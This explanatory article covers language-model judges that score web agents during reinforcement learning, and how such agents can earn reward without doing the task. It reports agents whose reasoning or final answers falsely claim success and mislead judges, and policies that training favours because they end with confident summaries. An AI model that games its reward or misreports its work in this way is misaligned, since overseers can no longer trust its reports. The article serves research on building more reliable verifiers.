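# Language models as reward judges for web agents, and the risk of reward hacking

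## Web agents, rewards and the need for a judge

A web agent is a language model that carries out a task in a web browser by reading pages, clicking, typing and moving between addresses until it treats the task as finished. Many developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is hard because, on most live websites, an outsider has no program that can tell whether the agent did what the user wanted. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, which reads screenshots and logs of the attempt and classifies it as a success or failure. This verdict becomes the reward, so the agent can learn to exploit flaws in the judge and score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

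### One task, step by step

Take the instruction "put the cheapest organic blueberries in the cart". An attempt that goes well might run as follows.

| Step | Observation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The shop's home page, with a search box | Search for "organic blueberries" |
| 2 | A results page, most popular first; the top organic pack costs $5.49 | Sort by price, lowest first |
| 3 | The sorted list; the first organic pack costs $3.99 | Click "Add to cart" next to that pack |
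| 4 | The same page; the cart counter shows 1 | Open the cart |
| 5 | The cart page, with one organic pack at $3.99 | Finish with the answer "The cheapest organic blueberries, at $3.99, are in your cart" |

Systems differ in what the agent observes. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a set of test websites where the agent receives the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current page. That content can be a screenshot, the DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements) or the accessibility tree, a smaller version of the DOM that keeps each element's role and text. The agent can refer to elements by number, so "click [1582]" presses the "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sent an agent to live sites. The agent worked mainly from screenshots with numbered boxes drawn over the clickable elements, and it ended a task with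 a special action that returned an answer to the user.

A trajectory is the record of one attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes it as o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where o is an observation, a is an action, and r is the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting. The table leaves out the reasoning. At step 2, for example, the agent might have written that the list is not in order of price.

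The agent could also get the task wrong and still end with the sentence in the last row. It may skip the sorting and add the $5.49 pack; He and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked for the cheapest product, may name a cheap one that is on the screen. The click may have no effect because the shop requires a postcode first. The agent may also add the right pack along with something nobody ordered, a side effect that Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, almost always treat as a failed outcome. "Cheapest" is also ambiguous, since the lowest price per pack and the lowest price per kilo can pick out different products.

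### What the reward has to do

In reinforcement learning, the agent being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. The policy attempts a task, usually many times, and receives a reward at the end of each attempt, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. An update then changes the model's parameters to make the actions in rewarded attempts more probable. One common method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, puts typical attempts at 50 to 200 steps, with no reward before the last one. A single number is therefore the only information about which of those steps helped. If an attempt fails, for example by leaving the shopping cart empty, but still earns a 1,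 the update makes its actions more probable, just as it would for a successful attempt.

Hu and colleagues also separate the state of the environment from what the agent observes. In the blueberry example, the state includes the shop's own record of the cart, while the observation is a picture of a cart page, which may be out of date or incomplete. The user cares about the state, but the reward has to be based on whatever the trainer can inspect.

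### Programs that check success

The trainer can inspect nearly everything on a website that the researchers run themselves. WebArena has its own copies of a shop, a forum, a software development platform and a content management system, and Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks for them from 241 templates. Each task has its own check.

For questions, the check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. The strictest version requires identical text, and a looser one only requires the answer to contain certain strings, such as a customer's name and email address. A third version gives a language model a small role in scoring by asking GPT-4 whether the two answers mean the same thing, since "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" should both pass.

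For tasks that involve changing something on a site or reaching a particular page, a short program checks the result. It locates the relevant content through a database query, an API call or a selector that picks out one element of a page, then checks that content for required text. For example, one task is to post a question on the forum about needing a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that its URL belongs to the New York section and that its body contains "a car in NYC". If the task is only to reach a certain page, comparing the final URL with the expected one is enough.

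A check for the blueberries would read the contents of the cart. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) defines "exact-cart success" as a cart that holds only the target items, in exactly the target quantities. A weaker condition in the paper requires only at least the target quantity of each item. An agent that added three packs, or one pack and a melon, would pass the weaker test and fail the exact one. Neither test depends on the steps the agent took or on what it claimed at the end.

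### Why the checks do not carry over to live sites

The most obvious obstacle is access, since a training team cannot query the database of a supermarket it does not own. It can still read the page address and the page elements, which any browser receives, but those show only what the site sends, and selectors break when the site changes. Hu and colleagues list updates, redesigns and A/B tests (different versions of a page for different visitors) among the reasons interfaces keep changing. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, consider checks on page elements brittle and tied to single tasks. They make the same complaint about desktop software, which rarely gives a machine-readable sign that a task is complete.

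The right answer can also change over time. A check that names the $3.99 pack becomes wrong when another brand goes on sale. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own sites partly to avoid unpredictable changes in content and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. A study by He and colleagues used live sites instead, and only 22.3% of its 643 tasks on 15 popular sites had a reference answer that the researchers considered complete and stable. The other tasks were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on current information such as flight prices.

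Rule-based checks can also reject successes that their designers did not foresee. Lù and colleagues give the example of a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name, so the answer was rejected. Across their benchmark, rules of this kind undercounted successes.

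Writing the programs is also laborious. Three WebArena authors proficient in JavaScript wrote them, and annotating a task meant carrying it out in full and examining the intermediate states. That is feasible for 812 tasks on a handful of sites, but it seems unlikely to keep up with training on thousands of tasks across the open web.

The agent's own report of success is an easy alternative, but it can be wrong. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, records a food order in which the agent added two items, wrote that both were correct and went on to the checkout. The agent asserted that the order was complete, but no order went through because the final request to the server lacked the cart's identifier.

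### How model judges came in

He et al. built an early judge of this kind in January 2024 to score the web agent WebVoyager on tasks with no fixed answer. They gave GPT-4V, a model that reads images, the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks that people had also labelled, GPT-4V agreed with the human verdict 75.3% of the time when it saw one screenshot and 85.3% when it saw all of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.51 to 0.70, about the level that the human annotators reached among themselves before discussion. He et al. used the verdicts only to measure the agent's performance. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses the protocol for comparison with earlier results, with GPT-4o in place of the deprecated GPT-4V.

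The step from measuring to improving came three months later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tried two designs. One showed the final screenshot directly to GPT-4V; the other had a smaller model describe the screenshot in words and a language model reason over the description. Their best judge matched WebArena's own checks on 82.1% of tasks. They then put the verdicts to work in two ways:

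- **Retries.** An agent attempted a WebArena task, and if the judge rejected the attempt, the agent reflected on the failure and tried again. With GPT-4V as judge the success rate rose by 29% in relative terms.
- **Training data.** The judge scored individual steps in 737 trajectories from an agent operating iPhone apps, and the agent trained only on the steps that the judge considered useful. It went from 8 to 14 successes on 52 test tasks.

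The second result is small, and half of it did not come from the judge, because training on the unfiltered trajectories already brought the agent to 11. A larger Android experiment is more convincing. The agent started at 15 successes out of 96 and reached 18.9 on average without the filter and 26.0 with it.

In these experiments the judge sorted a batch of existing attempts. In reinforcement learning, the updated policy produces new attempts, the same judge scores them, and the scores are used to update the policy again. Sumyk and Kosovan train desktop agents this way, using a vision-language model as a judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot.

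### Two kinds of error

On its own, an agreement figure such as 82.1% is weak evidence of a judge's quality. The agent that Pan and colleagues judged on WebArena succeeded on about 15% of tasks, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the checks about 85% of the time and been useless as a reward. A judge's usefulness for training depends on whether it errs by accepting failed attempts or by rejecting successful ones.

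Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at shopping tasks like the blueberries one, and careful human review finds 40 real successes. These counts are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task done | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Task not done | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 failed attempts that the judge accepted are false positives. The false-positive rate is their share of all failed attempts, 12 out of 60, or 20%. The 4 successes it rejected are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is their share of all successes, 4 out of 40, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, 36 out of 48, or 75%.

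Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If both error rates stay the same but a weaker agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 9 real successes and 18 failures. Precision drops to 33%, while overall agreement falls only from 84% to 81%. A policy early in its training may succeed this rarely.

False positives in practice resemble the failed blueberry attempts above. Lù and colleagues describe an agent told to buy the cheapest cereal of a certain kind. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. *ShopGym* (2026), a framework of simulated shops, automatically fails any attempt that the agent did not end deliberately. Otherwise, a judge might accept an attempt that ran out of time with the right product on the page but nothing in the cart.

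Whether false negatives or false positives do more harm depends on how the judge is used. When the judge only decides whether the agent should retry, Pan and colleagues found in a preliminary study that false negatives did more harm, because the agent had to redo a task it had already finished and nearly always failed the second time. For training, Sumyk and Kosovan consider false positives worse. A false negative mostly slows learning by withholding a reward, but a false positive rewards the wrong behaviour and makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

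### Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model is any model whose output is used as the reward in training, as a proxy for the true goal. A learned reward model is one that developers have fitted to labelled examples or human preferences. A general language model prompted to judge whether the blueberries are in the cart is also a reward model if its verdict is used to update the agent.

The standard formal treatment of what can go wrong is by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They describe reward hacking as a situation where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

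J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true goal rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy A sorts by price and gets the right blueberries in 60% of attempts, and the judge accepts exactly those attempts. Policy B picks the first organic pack on the list, which is right 30% of the time, but it always ends with a confident summary. The judge accepts 80% of B's attempts, so training on its verdicts favours B.

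A proxy reward can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms. If the robot earns reward for only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If it earns reward for only the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worse for the owner. But such safe cases require a restricted set of policies. When every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way.

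Language-model agents choose actions with some randomness, so we should not expect a judge that makes errors to meet that standard. However, the result shows only that there is some pair of policies for which the judge prefers the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative because training may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

The word "hacking" does not imply any intent to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as written. It distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, though the boundary between them is fuzzy. The reward is flawed if, for example, the judge accepts an empty cart because the summary sounds right. If the test shop fails to clear the cart between attempts, so that the blueberries are already there when the agent arrives, that is a gap in the environment.

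## How a judge reads a web page and reaches a verdict

A judge takes a task and an agent's trajectory and returns a verdict. Lù and colleagues describe this in two steps. The first converts the trajectory into a representation that a language model can read, such as a bare list of actions, a screenshot of the last page or another model's summary of the run. In the second, the language model reads this representation alongside the task and decides whether the agent succeeded. The model cannot take account of anything the representation leaves out, so two judges that use the same model but different representations can disagree about the same run.

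### What each input can and cannot show

| Input | What it can show | What it can miss | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last screenshot | The page as it stood when the agent stopped | Everything earlier, and any part of the page outside the picture | The site draws the page; the agent chooses where to stop |
| All screenshots | Intermediate pages, such as a sorted list | Pages that the agent never opened | The site draws the pages; the agent chooses the route |
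| Accessibility tree | Text, roles and hidden attributes of page elements | Layout and the content of pictures | As for screenshots |
| Action log | What the agent clicked and typed, in order | Whether the site responded | The agent |
| Reasoning | Why the agent chose an action | Whether it had read the page correctly | The agent |
| Final answer | What the agent told the user | Whether that was true | The agent |

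A page can look finished even though the site has received nothing. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) lists filling in a form without clicking "Submit" among the common failures of agents on live websites. The last screenshot of such a run shows all the right values. The action log would reveal the missing click, but it does not show whether a click worked. It records a click on "Add to cart" whether or not the shop accepted it.

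The correct verdict sometimes depends on a single early screenshot. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to look up how well an image-captioning model performs. It opened the abstract of the relevant paper, which reports an improvement of 2.8% on a standard metric, but told the user 6.2%. Only the screenshot of the abstract reveals the mistake. In another case, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, sorted by price and picked a car, although a cheaper one was still visible in the list. A human annotator was at first inclined to pass the run because the method looked sound.

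Giving the judge every screenshot instead of only the last one does not make it fully reliable. In tests by Xue and colleagues, OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. As its runs grew longer, agreement with human reviewers fell both for a judge that read only the last screenshot and for one that read them all. Some agents also capture the full length of a page, while others capture only the part that fits in the browser window.

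To test how much each input mattered, Lù and colleagues varied what a judge running on GPT-4o mini, a small model, could see of the final page. With the screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it accepted were real successes. With the accessibility tree instead, the figure was 61.5%, though the judge recognised more of the true successes. With both, it was 62.1%, lower than with the screenshot alone, and the researchers attributed the drop to distraction. With neither, and so no view of the page, the figure was still 60.7%.

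*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on web, phone and desktop tasks. The judges normally read the last five screenshots plus the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. Choosing different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times that on web tasks, where the words an agent types contain information missing from the last few screenshots. Removing the text also changed 22.7% of individual verdicts, compared with 5–7% when the screenshots were changed.

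Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's own narrative than on the screen. That is probably partly right, but the narrative includes both the agent's reasoning and the record of its actions. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, so most of the useful text seems to be the record of actions. The screenshot tests also replaced some frames with others, which is a milder change than deleting a whole category of input.

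### Which inputs the agent writes or selects

A web agent's judge has to infer the outcome, which is a change on a site or a fact found there, from evidence that the policy partly produced. A text reward model also scores what the policy wrote, but that text, such as a chatbot's poem, is itself the outcome, and the reward model receives all of it.

The agent's reasoning and final answer are the clearest examples of text that can mislead a judge. Lù and colleagues report a run in which the user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. A judge without the screenshot repeated the claim and marked the run as successful. In a longer office task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge wrote in its explanation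 that the agent had applied the filter.

Text that the agent types into a page reaches the judge inside a screenshot, where it is less obvious that the agent wrote it. If the agent searches for "cheapest organic blueberries", the results page shows that phrase above a list of products. The judge may treat the list as an answer to the query, even though the shop's search engine may have ignored the word "cheapest".

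The agent also determines which screenshots exist, because it decides which pages to open, how far to scroll and which page to leave open at the end. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent was asked about the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. It checked only one of the conference's two divisions before answering. Nothing in its screenshots contradicts the answer, because it never opened the page that might have done so.

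Other evidence is harder for the agent to shape. The agent does not set the prices on a shop's pages, and a confirmation page with an order number normally appears only after an order has gone through. For this reason, Xue and colleagues expect self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own writing, to be milder in a judge that mainly reads screenshots. The tendency did appear in judges that read the agent's answer. When He and colleagues had three models each score agents built on all three, every model gave the highest success rate to the agent built on itself. Even a judge without this bias would see only the pages that the agent chose to visit, a problem that Xue and colleagues' argument about authorship does not address.

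### A single final screenshot

In the simplest design, the system takes a screenshot of the page when the agent stops and sends it to a vision-language model together with the task. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of success or failure. Sumyk and Kosovan's desktop judge works this way, while Pan and colleagues' judge also receives a record of the agent's actions.

Judging only the final page takes one model call, however long the run was. It suits tasks whose whole result is visible on that page, such as opening a particular product page. It does badly when the evidence appeared only on earlier pages. A typical case is a task to buy the cheapest product, because the final cart page doesn't show competing prices.

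Lù and colleagues use a single call to judge whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating actions. The judge receives the final page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree, along with the agent's reasoning and actions. Side effects proved very hard to detect this way. In the tests with GPT-4o mini, only about 7% of the runs flagged for side effects actually had them.

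### The WebVoyager evaluator

The WebVoyager judge (He et al.) receives the agent's final answer and screenshots, but no log of its actions. It compares these with the instruction, explains its assessment, and returns a verdict of success or no success. The judge does this in a single model call, at temperature 0 to make the output as repeatable as possible.

The prompt sets the main rules for the verdict. A task with two parts fails if the agent completed only one, and the judge must not assume things that the screenshots do not show. The prompt also warns that a language model wrote the answer and that it may not match the screenshots. If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge must trust the screenshot. If the answer includes something the screenshots neither confirm nor contradict, the judge is told to "choose to believe the content".

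The second rule is useful when the task is to summarise reviews, because the summary will not appear on any page and a judge that required it to would reject every attempt. But the rule also covers plain factual claims, so an agent can get credit for a price that appears in no frame. Xue and colleagues found that invented content in the agents' answers was a main reason this judge accepted failed runs.

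The judge's other weakness is long runs. The original WebVoyager agent could take at most 15 steps, and all its screenshots fitted into one prompt. The version of the judge that Rosset and colleagues tested keeps only the last 30 screenshots of a longer run by default, so it doesn't see the earliest pages.

### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep the important intermediate frames without passing on all of them. It works in three stages.

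1. A model reads only the task and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that the task states explicitly. For a restaurant search these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. A model describes each screenshot separately and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it contributes to judging the task. Screenshots with a score of 3 or more go forward.
3. A model receives the task, the key points, the full action log, the selected screenshots and the reasons for selecting them, and returns success or failure.

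WebJudge deliberately leaves out the agent's final answer, because some agents do not return one and the researchers had seen that invented answers often misled other judges. This leaves WebJudge with little evidence when the task is to give the user an answer. In one run that Rosset and colleagues discuss, an agent reached the right page of neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn and extracted their names. The screenshots look like a success, but the agent never gave the list to the user.

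WebJudge's prompts set strict rules for how an agent completes a task. If the task asks for the "cheapest" or "newest" item, the agent must use the site's sort or filter function. A price filter must match the requested range exactly, so a filter of $0–$200 fails a request for $25–$200. Typing all the requirements into a search box does not count, because the results may not satisfy them. With these rules, the judge relies less on the agent's claims, since a sort is recorded in the log and usually visible on the page.

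They also make the judge check how the agent reached a result instead of whether the result is correct. A shopper can find the cheapest of six items on a short page by reading every price, without sorting them. The prompt that Xue and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, makes an exception when the page already displays every available item. Their general-purpose prompt has no such exception, so it could lead the judge to reject a correct result. It does add a rule against agents that repeat actions without progress, including those that never click "Save" or "Submit".

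Scoring each screenshot separately takes more calls as the run gets longer, so Xue and colleagues also trained a small model for that stage. It is less clear how many screenshots reach the final prompt, because Rosset and colleagues give a cap of five in one place and about 30 to 50 in another. The difference matters because putting 50 screenshots in one prompt brings back some of the crowding that the selection was meant to prevent.

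### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a much larger system called the Universal Verifier, with about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. It starts from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and works out the evidence for each criterion separately.

A model writes the rubric from the task alone, before any part of the system has read the agent's run. In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run against it, so the model had access to what the agent had done and wrote lenient criteria that the agent had already met. If such a judge had supplied a training reward, the standard would have shifted to fit whatever the policy did.

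Several other faults turned up in automatically written rubrics:

- Phantom criteria demand things that nobody asked for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also wanted ticket information and links, and the agent scored 5 out of 9, a failure. With those criteria gone it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.
- Cascading errors punish one mistake several times. An agent had to find the member of two boy bands with the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric deducts points for the choice but still gives credit for correctly looking up the net worth of the man it had picked.
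- Some criteria test a neighbouring quantity, such as the number of remote job postings when the question was how many people work remotely. An agent can then pass with an answer to the wrong question.
- Some criteria should apply only in certain circumstances. The researchers' example is an instruction to buy organic blueberries, or non-organic ones if the organic are unavailable. The rubric marks such criteria as conditional, and the system decides later, from the screenshots, which of them count.

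Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the development of a single system.

The system first scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. For each criterion, it keeps the k most relevant screenshots (five in the researchers' example) and breaks ties in favor of later ones, which are more likely to show the current state of the site. An early screenshot can therefore be kept even if it is relevant to only one criterion. A model then extracts what each selected screenshot shows about the criterion it was selected for.

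The system then uses the evidence from the screenshots to settle the conditional criteria, check the rubric's assumptions against what the site offered, and rescore everything. Comparing the new scores with the text-only ones helps expose invented claims. A scorer that has the screenshots from the start may use them to support a claim that the agent made without any basis.

Screenshots take precedence over what the agent wrote, as in the WebVoyager evaluator, but the rule for claims that the screenshots neither confirm nor contradict is nearly the opposite. A claim that no screenshot supports counts as a fabrication and fails. So does an answer that required pages the agent never opened, as in the ice hockey case. The agent may still draw conclusions from what is missing. For example, "no online booking" is an acceptable answer if no page of a small business's site has a booking form.

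**Looking for side effects.** A rubric written in advance cannot list every way an agent might exceed its task, so a separate pass searches the run for lasting changes that the user did not request and adds them to the rubric as new criteria. For example, one agent that was asked to compare delivery options for a car part at two shops also put the part in a cart.

The system then reports two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

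r = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ, with both sums over the criteria i in A.

Here eᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion i, mᵢ is the maximum for that criterion, and A is the set of criteria that apply. One task in the paper asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, or whether there are no flights on the given dates. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so r = 10/13, or about 0.77. If no direct flight had existed, the last criterion would have dropped out of both sums and the score would have been 9/9. To convert this score to a yes or no, the researchers use a threshold of 0.8.

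The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. Such a user would accept an agent rounding $5.95 to $6, but not adding a warranty to the order. The process and outcome scores differ mainly when the site blocks the agent. If an agent finds the right product, hits a login wall and reports it clearly, it can earn full process credit, but its outcome score is 0 because the user has nothing in the cart. Choosing the wrong product lowers the process score and normally makes the outcome score 0 as well.

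Another careful team might choose some of these standards differently. For a task that ends with buying a face wash on Amazon, under the rubric, the agent should stop just before paying, because the user has not authorised the payment. Lù and colleagues' annotators failed the agent that left the cereal in the cart, but that shop was a test site and no money was at stake.

The system made 65 model calls, many of them in parallel, to judge a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, whereas the WebVoyager evaluator makes one. The system can also repeat the final scoring steps several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome.

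### The blueberries under four judges

The following example is invented. It applies the steps and prompts above, and a particular model could still decide otherwise.

Suppose the agent in the blueberry task skips the sorting. The $3.99 pack is further down the results, outside the screenshot, and the agent does not scroll to it. It adds the $5.49 organic pack at the top, opens the cart and finishes with the answer "The cheapest organic blueberries are in your cart."

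| Judge | Evidence about "cheapest" | Likely verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single final screenshot | A cart with one organic pack at $5.49 and no other price | Success |
| WebVoyager evaluator | Screenshots without the $3.99 pack, and the agent's claim | Success |
| WebJudge | A key point that requires sorting, and a log without a sort | Failure |
| Universal Verifier | A price criterion, and a list that the agent saw only in part | Failure, with partial process credit |

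The WebVoyager evaluator could accept or reject the run. Its prompt forbids assumptions beyond the screenshots, so a strict model might reject it. But a more specific rule is to believe the answer when the screenshots don't show the relevant information, and here they show nothing about the cheaper pack. WebJudge doesn't read the agent's claim and has a simple test to apply.

Suppose the Universal Verifier's rubric gives 2 points for finding organic blueberries, 4 for identifying the cheapest pack and 4 for putting the chosen pack in the cart. A conditional criterion for reporting that the shop has no organic blueberries is not counted, because the shop has them. The agent fails to identify the cheapest pack but still gets the points for using the cart correctly, because an earlier error does not reduce the score for later steps. Its process score is (2 + 0 + 4)/10 = 0.6. With weights of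 4, 2 and 4, the same run would score 0.8, which just reaches the threshold for a good process. The outcome is a failure in both cases because the wrong product is in the cart.

The run is harder to judge if the agent does sort by price and the $3.99 pack is plainly visible, but the agent adds the $4.79 organic pack below it. The final screenshot is no more help than before. The WebVoyager evaluator now has a screenshot that contradicts the answer, and will reject the run if its model detects the contradiction. WebJudge will find that the agent sorted by price as required, so its verdict depends on whether its model also compares the prices in the list with the price in the cart. The Universal Verifier should send the sorted list to a model and ask which organic pack costs least. This is the same mistake as in the Porsche run, where a human annotator corrected their first impression only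 after reading the verifier's explanation.

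## How the verdict trains the agent

When a judge evaluates a finished agent, its mistakes distort only the reported score. During training, they also affect how the agent behaves in its next attempts.

Recent web-agent projects use verdicts to update the model in two main ways. Some train the model to imitate only the attempts that the judge accepted. Others use policy-gradient training, which makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and usually makes those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

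### Imitating accepted attempts

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, by imitation. The training set combines ten existing collections into 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of facts to verify for each task. One task, for example, is to find an upcoming concert by a pianist who won a prize at the Chopin Competition. Its rubric has nine facts in three groups, which cover the concert's eligibility, the pianist and the event details. Dropping one or two groups makes the task easier, so a weak agent can still earn some rewards.

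GPT-4o is also the judge. It picks out the relevant screenshots, checks them for the facts in the rubric, and separately checks whether they support every claim in the agent's answer. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every check. In one case, an agent was asked which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why. It listed the groups but gave only general reasons. A judge without the rubric accepted the answer, but the judge with the rubric rejected it because the agent had not given a reason for each group. A human reviewer also considered the attempt a failure.

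The update maximises the average, over tasks and attempts, of

1[R = 1] · Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ, task).

Here R is the reward, and 1[R = 1] equals 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. The sum is the log-probability of the agent's actions. Every accepted attempt has the same weight, and a rejected attempt has no effect.

With this method, the harm from false positives depends on the judge's precision. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, a quarter of the attempts the model imitates would be failures, or two-thirds for the weaker agent. A false negative only removes a good example. Bai and colleagues found that the rubric raised GPT-4o's precision but also made it reject more real successes, which they considered a good tradeoff for training.

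After each round of updates, the model makes new attempts and the judge scores them. The success rate on 1,167 test tasks, on websites not in the training set, rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Bai and colleagues describe only one evaluation protocol, so the test scores appear to come from the same judge as the rewards. If so, part of the gain could come from answers that GPT-4o scores as successes even though the agent didn't complete the task.

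### One iteration of OpenWebRL

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used policy-gradient training on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model first trained on 412 successful demonstrations by a much larger model, then practised on about 2,200 tasks selected from the WebGym collection.

1. The system draws tasks from the training set and starts five attempts at each.
2. The attempts run in parallel on live websites, in up to 100 isolated browsers. An attempt ends when the agent calls a "done" action with its answer, when it reaches the limit of 15 steps (30 in a later stage), or when something breaks.
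3. Fixed rules check the format and the way the attempt ended. Each response must close the agent's reasoning and contain an action that the browser can execute. An attempt that stops because of repeated format errors gets a reward of −1. One that runs out of steps or gives no answer gets 0, without a judge call.
4. GPT-4.1 judges the finished attempts. It reads the task, the final answer, three recent screenshots and the history of actions, including short messages from the browser about what each action did. A program converts the verdict to 1 or 0. If the call times out, the system can leave that attempt out of the update.
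5. The system compares the rewards within each group of five and gives every attempt an advantage, which is a positive or negative weight. It discards groups in which all the rewards are identical and continues until it has 48 usable groups.
6. The update raises or lowers the probability of the agent's responses according to these advantages. It goes over the same attempts twice, and the updated model starts the next iteration.

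One task was to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The agent searched for "dentist", applied the five-star filter and named a dentist 0.2 miles away, but it never entered the zip code, and the site was searching around Quincy, Washington. The judge cited the location shown in the screenshots and rejected the attempt, which corresponds to a reward of 0.

A typical run made about 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545.5 in total, or 1.3 cents each. The main stage of 90 iterations took about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The cost of judging helps explain why training uses simpler judges than evaluation does. At the same price per call, judging as many attempts with the Universal Verifier, which makes 65 calls per attempt, would cost about $35,000, though the actual cost would depend on the length of each call's input.

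The agent's average success rate on three benchmarks of live websites rose from 52.0% after the demonstrations to 68.4%. GPT-4o and o4-mini judged these tests, while a different OpenAI model judged the agent in training. This makes the gain more convincing than if the training judge had measured it, although related models may share weaknesses.

Yang and colleagues also trained the same starting model to imitate only accepted attempts. Rewards in training were competitive at first, but success on test tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while policy-gradient training raised it above 50%. GPT-4.1 judged both the training and these tests, so a weakness specific to that judge probably doesn't explain the decline. The imitation run also used a different rule for assembling batches, so the comparison is not entirely clean. The result doesn't show that imitation must fail, either. Bai and colleagues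 made large gains with it using a pool of tasks more than 100 times as large, though their results levelled off and then slipped when they concentrated training on a smaller set of harder tasks.

### How GRPO weighs a verdict

Yang and colleagues adapted GRPO, which computes the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε).

Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

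If the judge accepts one attempt in a group of eight, with rewards of 0 or 1, then μ = 1/8 = 0.125. The population standard deviation, which the table uses, divides by the group size and gives σ = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Ignoring ε, the accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each rejected attempt gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The sample standard deviation divides by seven and would give +2.47 and −0.35.

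| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0 (group discarded) |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 (group discarded) | None |

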